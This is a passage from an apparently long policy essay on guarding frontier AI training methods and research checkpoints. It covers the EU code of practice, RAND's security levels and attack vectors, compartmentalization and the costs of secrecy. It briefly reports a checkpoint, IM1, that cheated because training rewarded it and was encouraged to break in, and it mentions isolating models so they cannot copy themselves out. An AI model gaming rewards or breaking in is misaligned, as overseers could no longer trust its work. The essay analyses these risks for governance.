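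The Luna case is closer to what a recipient would want, because Sol presumably had OpenAI's own tools and methods to work with. Epoch's test required a new idea, and PostTrainBench required an agent to build a pipeline from nothing in ten hours. Someone with a stolen recipe needs neither, because the agent would have working code to adapt, and current agents are much better at that than at inventing methods or starting from nothing. A developer with few engineers could rent such agents from the leading labs to supply some of the skill it lacks, although a lab that noticed the work might cut off the developer's access.

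### How far behind the followers are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones reflects the combined effect of publication, copying, independent research and limited chips. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

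Other measures give somewhat longer lags:

- Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks.
- Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. This was before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

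Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed models by about 4.4 months on long agent tasks. The length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). By the same estimate, open models double their task length every 3.9 months, so they are catching up.

Resources may matter more than secrets, judging by Amazon's Ergo model. Amazon shut down its main AI research lab in July 2026, and few people expected a strong model from the company. Lambert describes Ergo's architecture as fairly standard, with about a trillion weights. So a company with plenty of money and its own chips could get within six months of the frontier, apparently without an unusual design, though Amazon may have undisclosed training methods.

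The lags also put a rough limit on how much a leaked recipe could speed up a rival. The leak saves the time the rival would have needed on its own, minus the time it needs to use the recipe. If the rival would have needed four months and has to spend three training a whole model, it gains one month. If it already has a base model and needs only one month of agentic training, it gains three months. If nobody else would have found the recipe for a year, the same month of training gives a gain of eleven months.

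T should be somewhat longer than the published lags for a research checkpoint, because a lab may have such a model months before anyone releases a comparable one. The lags are also averages over many skills, so they are weak evidence about any single method. A lab that believes it has found something new can only guess how long others would take to find it. It should not guess too high, because OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret and a competitor still published a working method in just over four months.

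## Protecting weights and protecting methods: the European code and RAND's security levels

Although a lab can only guess how long others would take to find its training method, it can decide how well to guard the method until then. Most security rules for AI concern weights, including the European Union's code for advanced models. Under the code, a developer's duty to protect a model ends when the developer deletes the weights.

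### What the European code protects

The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code offers one way to meet them. Independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not listed as signatories. The Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

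The sixth commitment in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to protect a model and its physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

An appendix lists the expected measures, though a developer may replace them with others that achieve the same aims. The developer should:

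- keep an internal register of every device and location where it stores the weights;
- receive an alert if someone copies them to a device it does not manage;
- encrypt them with keys of at least 256 bits, and decrypt them only into temporary memory;
- limit which people and programs can reach them, and check those permissions at least every six months;
- run background checks on staff who might get access, and isolate running models so that they cannot copy themselves out.

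The register would help most with deletion. In July 2026 OpenAI, a signatory to the code, took six days longer to find one of IM1's sister checkpoints than to lock the others. A complete register would have listed the missing checkpoint.

The measures specific to one asset all concern model parameters. In the appendix, Samwald and colleagues mention training data only as something to check for tampering, which protects the model but doesn't keep the data secret. Training methods, environments and trajectories do not appear. They still get some protection, because good passwords, software updates and network controls guard everything on a company's computers.

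The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) went further than the final version. It also required developers to protect "associated assets such as unreleased algorithmic insights" and to meet the third of the five security levels that RAND had defined for weights, which meant withstanding well-resourced criminals and insiders. The final version lets each developer set its own security goal. However, the draft required protection of weights and associated assets only until the developer deleted or published the weights. A lab that deleted a research checkpoint could therefore have stopped guarding the method, even though the method was then the main thing left to steal.

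The AI Act itself leaves room for a broader reading. *Recital 115*, on the European Commission's website, lists algorithms and data sets, as well as weights and servers, among the things developers could secure. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

The code's protection of weights has limits too. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index, so if a lab kept its checkpoint, the duty to protect it might lapse within half a year. The exemption would be harder to apply to a checkpoint that was unusually persistent but otherwise ordinary. The AI Act also exempts research and development on models before they reach the market, so the code may not cover a checkpoint that a lab never intends to sell.

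### OpenAI's framework and US export controls

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets the European code and a California law on frontier AI. OpenAI counts training data among its critical assets, along with weights and customer data. That is broader than the code and would presumably include trajectories saved for training. However, the company describes its strongest protections, such as approval by several people and detailed access logs, as being for weights. It doesn't name training methods as a critical asset, although its staff screening and monitoring should help protect them.

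The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A model like IM1 could fall into the internal group, but the framework has no rule on when to delete such a model.

US export controls can cover know-how as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations apply to "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and an American company can "export" it by telling a foreign national inside the United States. But published information is exempt, and a company usually needs a licence only if the information relates to something on the government's control list. Advanced chips are on that list, so chip designs are much more clearly covered than a method for training agents. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful unpublished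 models, but not the methods used to produce them, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 also concerned a finished model. A lab therefore can't rely on export law to keep an agentic training method in the country.

### What RAND means by an insight

RAND's July 2026 study addresses algorithmic insights, which these rules mostly leave out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight can concern a model's initial training, its post-training, or ways to run it more cheaply or get better results from it. Agentic training belongs mainly to post-training.

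The definition leaves out weights, computing power, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public, so it probably doesn't cover a saved set of trajectories, though it does cover the technique for producing and filtering them. The omission matters because trajectories can pass much of a model's skill to its successors, as DeepSeek's did. A lab that followed the European code for its weights and RAND's advice for its methods could still leave its trajectories poorly guarded.

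RAND describes each insight by six characteristics. Four affect how hard it is to protect: its size, how many people need access, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can observe it. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies all six to two invented parts of a recipe.

| Characteristic | A rule for how hard tasks should be | Software that runs the environments |
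|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | One sentence | Tens of thousands of lines |
| Access | Everyone who makes tasks | Many users, but few people who know all of it |
| Medium and location | Memory, messages, a settings file | A code repository |
| Observability | Almost none | Little |
| Transferability | Works for many models | Partly tied to the lab's own machines |
| Shelf life | Short if rivals run similar experiments | Short if rivals can build their own |

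Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which was compact enough to have leaked in an overheard phone call.

### Forty-four ways to lose a method

The study lists 44 "attack vectors", or ways someone could get hold of an insight, the most extreme being a military takeover. RAND had already identified 38 of them in earlier work on weights. The six new ones include former employees, surveillance from outside the building, and "elicitation", which means drawing information out of a researcher in conversation.

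Twenty experts helped assess these threats in May 2025, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten by correspondence. They judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of different strengths and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the judgments about attacks with those about defences to find levels where the proposed protection was too weak or too strong.

The experts worried most about people. They considered a careless remark at a conference a major risk that technical controls alone could not prevent. They also thought even an amateur could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and altered software components, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. The leaks through suppliers and staff described earlier fit this assessment.

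An AI system can leak an insight too. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's software might show an engineer something from a project she isn't allowed to see. A research checkpoint poses the same risk if staff use it for ordinary work, because a persistent agent that is stuck on a task may search widely for help.

These are judgments, not measured rates of theft. The participants included four specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how a thief would get in than how much a defence would slow research.

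### Five levels of protection

RAND matches each of its five levels to an attacker with a given staff and budget. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what changes at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Staff use a second step to sign in, and security software watches important computers |
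| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and use only secure channels |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Staff can't use their own devices or memory sticks, and software limits copying and looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state | Two people must be present to open the most sensitive material, and the company reviews publications and restricts foreign travel |
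| 5 | 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion | Staff can't work remotely or discuss the method outside secure areas, and some may have to live on site |

Level 3 includes measures that address two of the leaks described earlier. Controls on copying text between programs might have hindered Linwei Ding, and a rule that locks each software component to a set version might have kept the altered LiteLLM off Mercor's computers. Defence contractors already work under similar restrictions, so a frontier lab could plausibly adopt them.

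Level 4 would change a lab much more. Among other things, the lab could not use AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems, and staff would have to report certain relationships and take holidays so that colleagues could notice irregularities while they were away. Level 5 may require government help with security clearances and buildings.

Some of these measures take years to prepare, while a research checkpoint may exist for only a few months. A lab that finds that a new checkpoint is dangerous can lock the weights the same day, but it cannot build a shielded facility or vet its staff that quickly. By then, the people who trained the model have already discussed the method in ordinary offices. A lab that wants strong protection for the method must arrange it before training starts.

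### One recipe divided among four teams

RAND's main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing sensitive knowledge so that few people have all of it. Suppose a lab divides its agentic recipe among four teams. The first turns real programs into tasks like the billing fault, and the second writes the tests and rewards. The third chooses the learning rule and the order of the tasks. The fourth studies how the finished checkpoint behaves.

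An engineer who makes tasks now wants to know how difficult the next batch should be. The training team has found that the model improves fastest on tasks it solves about a quarter of the time, such as one where 16 of 64 attempts pass. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a similar request through their levels at an invented company, and the steps would look like this:

- **No compartments.** A colleague pastes the whole training plan into a chat channel with dozens of readers, and the engineer saves it on her laptop.
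- **Level 1.** The plan stays on secure company systems, but any employee's account can open it, so a thief needs only one password.
- **Level 2.** The engineer asks her manager, and the head of the training team sends a short summary. Nothing but habit and good judgment prevents him from sending the full plan.
- **Level 3.** Each team's knowledge has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. An authorised colleague writes the summary, and software records the transfer and raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged material before.
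- **Level 4.** Two people approve the request. The teams' files have separate encryption keys, and the engineer's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.
- **Level 5.** The teams work in separate secure buildings, and the engineer doesn't know who is on the training team. Her question goes through an administrator, and two people bring the answer on a storage device.

Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of breaking into each of the four teams, and the attempts are independent. If every team holds the whole recipe, the thief needs to break into only one, and the chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If each team holds only its own part, the thief must break into all four, and the chance of getting the whole recipe falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, though the chance of losing at least one part is still 59%. The attempts are not independent if the teams share an administrator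 or a supplier, which is why RAND recommends separate suppliers at level 5.

Compartments can keep a rival from getting the whole recipe, but they work less well for short insights, because the lab can't hide what a team needs for its work. The engineer's summary leaves out the learning rule and the failed experiments, but it has to include the advice to aim for tasks that the model solves a quarter of the time, which is itself a useful insight. She can remember it and take it to her next job, however carefully the lab delivers it.

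### Two terabytes and a few sentences

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A lab can make a file of that size hard to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its network, one of the defences in the European code. The table shows how long it would take to copy various assets out of the network at one megabyte per second. The software entry is based on an assumed 50,000 lines of 40 bytes each.

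| Asset | Approximate size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples | 17 gigabytes | 4.7 hours |
| Training software | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds |
| A 300-word note with the decisive idea | 2 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds |

The note is a billion times smaller than the weights, and a thief can take it without using the network. The limit gives a lab more than three weeks to notice that someone is copying the weights, and perhaps an afternoon for the trajectories, but it doesn't help protect the software or the note.

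But a whole recipe is rarely as short as that note. Claude Fable 5 could not match SDPO's results even when given the paper. A few sentences may be enough for a rival that has a similar system and lacks only one idea. A less advanced developer also needs the code and settings, which are easier to guard.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

In RAND's comparison, a thief with a model's weights and enough hardware can use the model at once, while a thief with a method must first train a model. But a method gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because a developer can apply it to one model after another and adapt it to different hardware. They argue that this makes certain insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

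Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful, although the technique alone would not have given them a working chatbot. Their advantage would have lasted until other developers learned how to do the same.

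The value of a stolen training method depends on how much the thief plans to spend on training. A method that cuts training costs by 30% saves $3 million for a developer that plans to spend $10 million, and $300 million for one that plans to spend $1 billion. It saves nothing for a criminal group that will never train a large model. Stolen weights could still be very useful to that group, because the hardware to run a model costs far less than a training run.

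Deletion therefore protects well against thieves with little computing power, who could do the most damage with a finished model and have little use for a recipe. It protects much less against a well-funded rival lab, which could use the recipe for years. The two sides disagree partly because the objection to the proposal is mainly about rival labs, while the strongest arguments for deletion are about theft by anyone.

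Agentic training makes the distinction between weights and methods less sharp. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training methods as a possible concern because they are fairly cheap, so a small team could use one to improve a public model such as Kimi K3. Weights can also help build later models, which RAND's contrast understates. Unlike saved trajectories, a stolen research checkpoint could act as a teacher in on-policy distillation and answer questions about tasks it had never seen.

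The weights also lose value quickly. The efficiency gains mentioned at the start are about threefold a year, and RAND also cites growth of about fivefold a year in the computing power used to train frontier models. Together they increase the effective computing power behind the best models about fifteenfold a year, so a stolen model soon falls behind. A method can lose value just as quickly if somebody publishes a better one.

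### An argument from 2024

People argued for protecting methods well before RAND's study. One argument, from 2024, was that labs should secure their methods even before their weights. The models of the day were not yet dangerous enough for the theft of their weights to matter much, but researchers were already working out the techniques that would produce far more powerful ones. On this view, stolen techniques could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. The example given was trading firms, which keep ideas secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour.

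It also predicted that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and that without better security they would leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. The prediction of a long lead has not held up well. DeepSeek followed o1 within 130 days, and no public evidence shows that it stole OpenAI's method. Secrecy seems to have given OpenAI a lead of months in that case, though it might protect a less obvious idea for longer.

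The point about timing has held up better, and it applies to research checkpoints. A lab develops the method before the checkpoint exists, and the method remains useful after the checkpoint is deleted, so the lab has to start guarding the method earlier and continue later than it does for the checkpoint.

### What secrecy costs

Experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the expense, though neither side denied the expense or the threat. Specialists in ordinary computer security doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, while most experts with a background in intelligence work thought them essential against a determined state.

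Separating the teams could make it harder to find out why a dangerous model misbehaves. OpenAI traced much of IM1's cheating to training that had rewarded it, which required people who could look at the model's behaviour, the environments and the scoring together. In the four-team example, the team that studies the checkpoint would see the cheating but not the tests that had encouraged it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes the highest security level particularly difficult. A lab could give a few investigators access to everything, but a rival could then learn the whole method by hiring one of them.

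Measures that hide training methods from rivals also make outside scrutiny harder, because they hide the methods from critics too. The European code, by contrast, requires a developer to send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report must include a general description of the training method and data, and an account of new techniques that could change the risks. Samwald and colleagues also expect it to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and in most cases they want independent evaluators to examine the model. The evaluators can get access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with few safeguards, and they must have their own security procedures.

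This is a reasonable compromise, since a regulator can judge a method from a general description without receiving the code, but it does mean more people could leak something. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warns of a related risk, that a test for dangerous abilities could become training material for someone who wants those abilities. The reporting duty begins when a lab plans to market the model, so a lab that trained a checkpoint only to study and delete it would not have to write a report on it. Outsiders would learn about the experiment only if the lab chose to tell them.

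Secrecy rules can also discourage employees from raising concerns. At RAND's level 4, the company reviews what staff publish and post online, so it could block an embarrassing safety finding as well as a leak. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers from level 2 onwards. The European code is weaker because it mentions not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities only as one example of a healthy risk culture. These provisions help an employee who goes to a regulator more than one who wants other researchers to check a result.

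In their work for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and let each organisation decide which insights to keep secret. This is reasonable, because the right choice depends on how much harm an insight could do and how soon others would find it, and researchers disagree about whether the wide spread of AI techniques does more good than harm. But it leaves the hardest decision to the developer, which has a commercial reason to call any profitable technique too dangerous to share.

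A lab that studies a research checkpoint should usually publish any ways it finds to detect cheating or to teach an agent to stop when a task is broken, even if the study was secret. These methods make other developers' models safer. The lab has more reason to keep a method secret if it makes agents much more persistent, especially if few others are close to finding it. Many findings fall into both categories. For example, to explain how to stop a reward from encouraging break-ins, a lab has to describe the reward that encouraged them.
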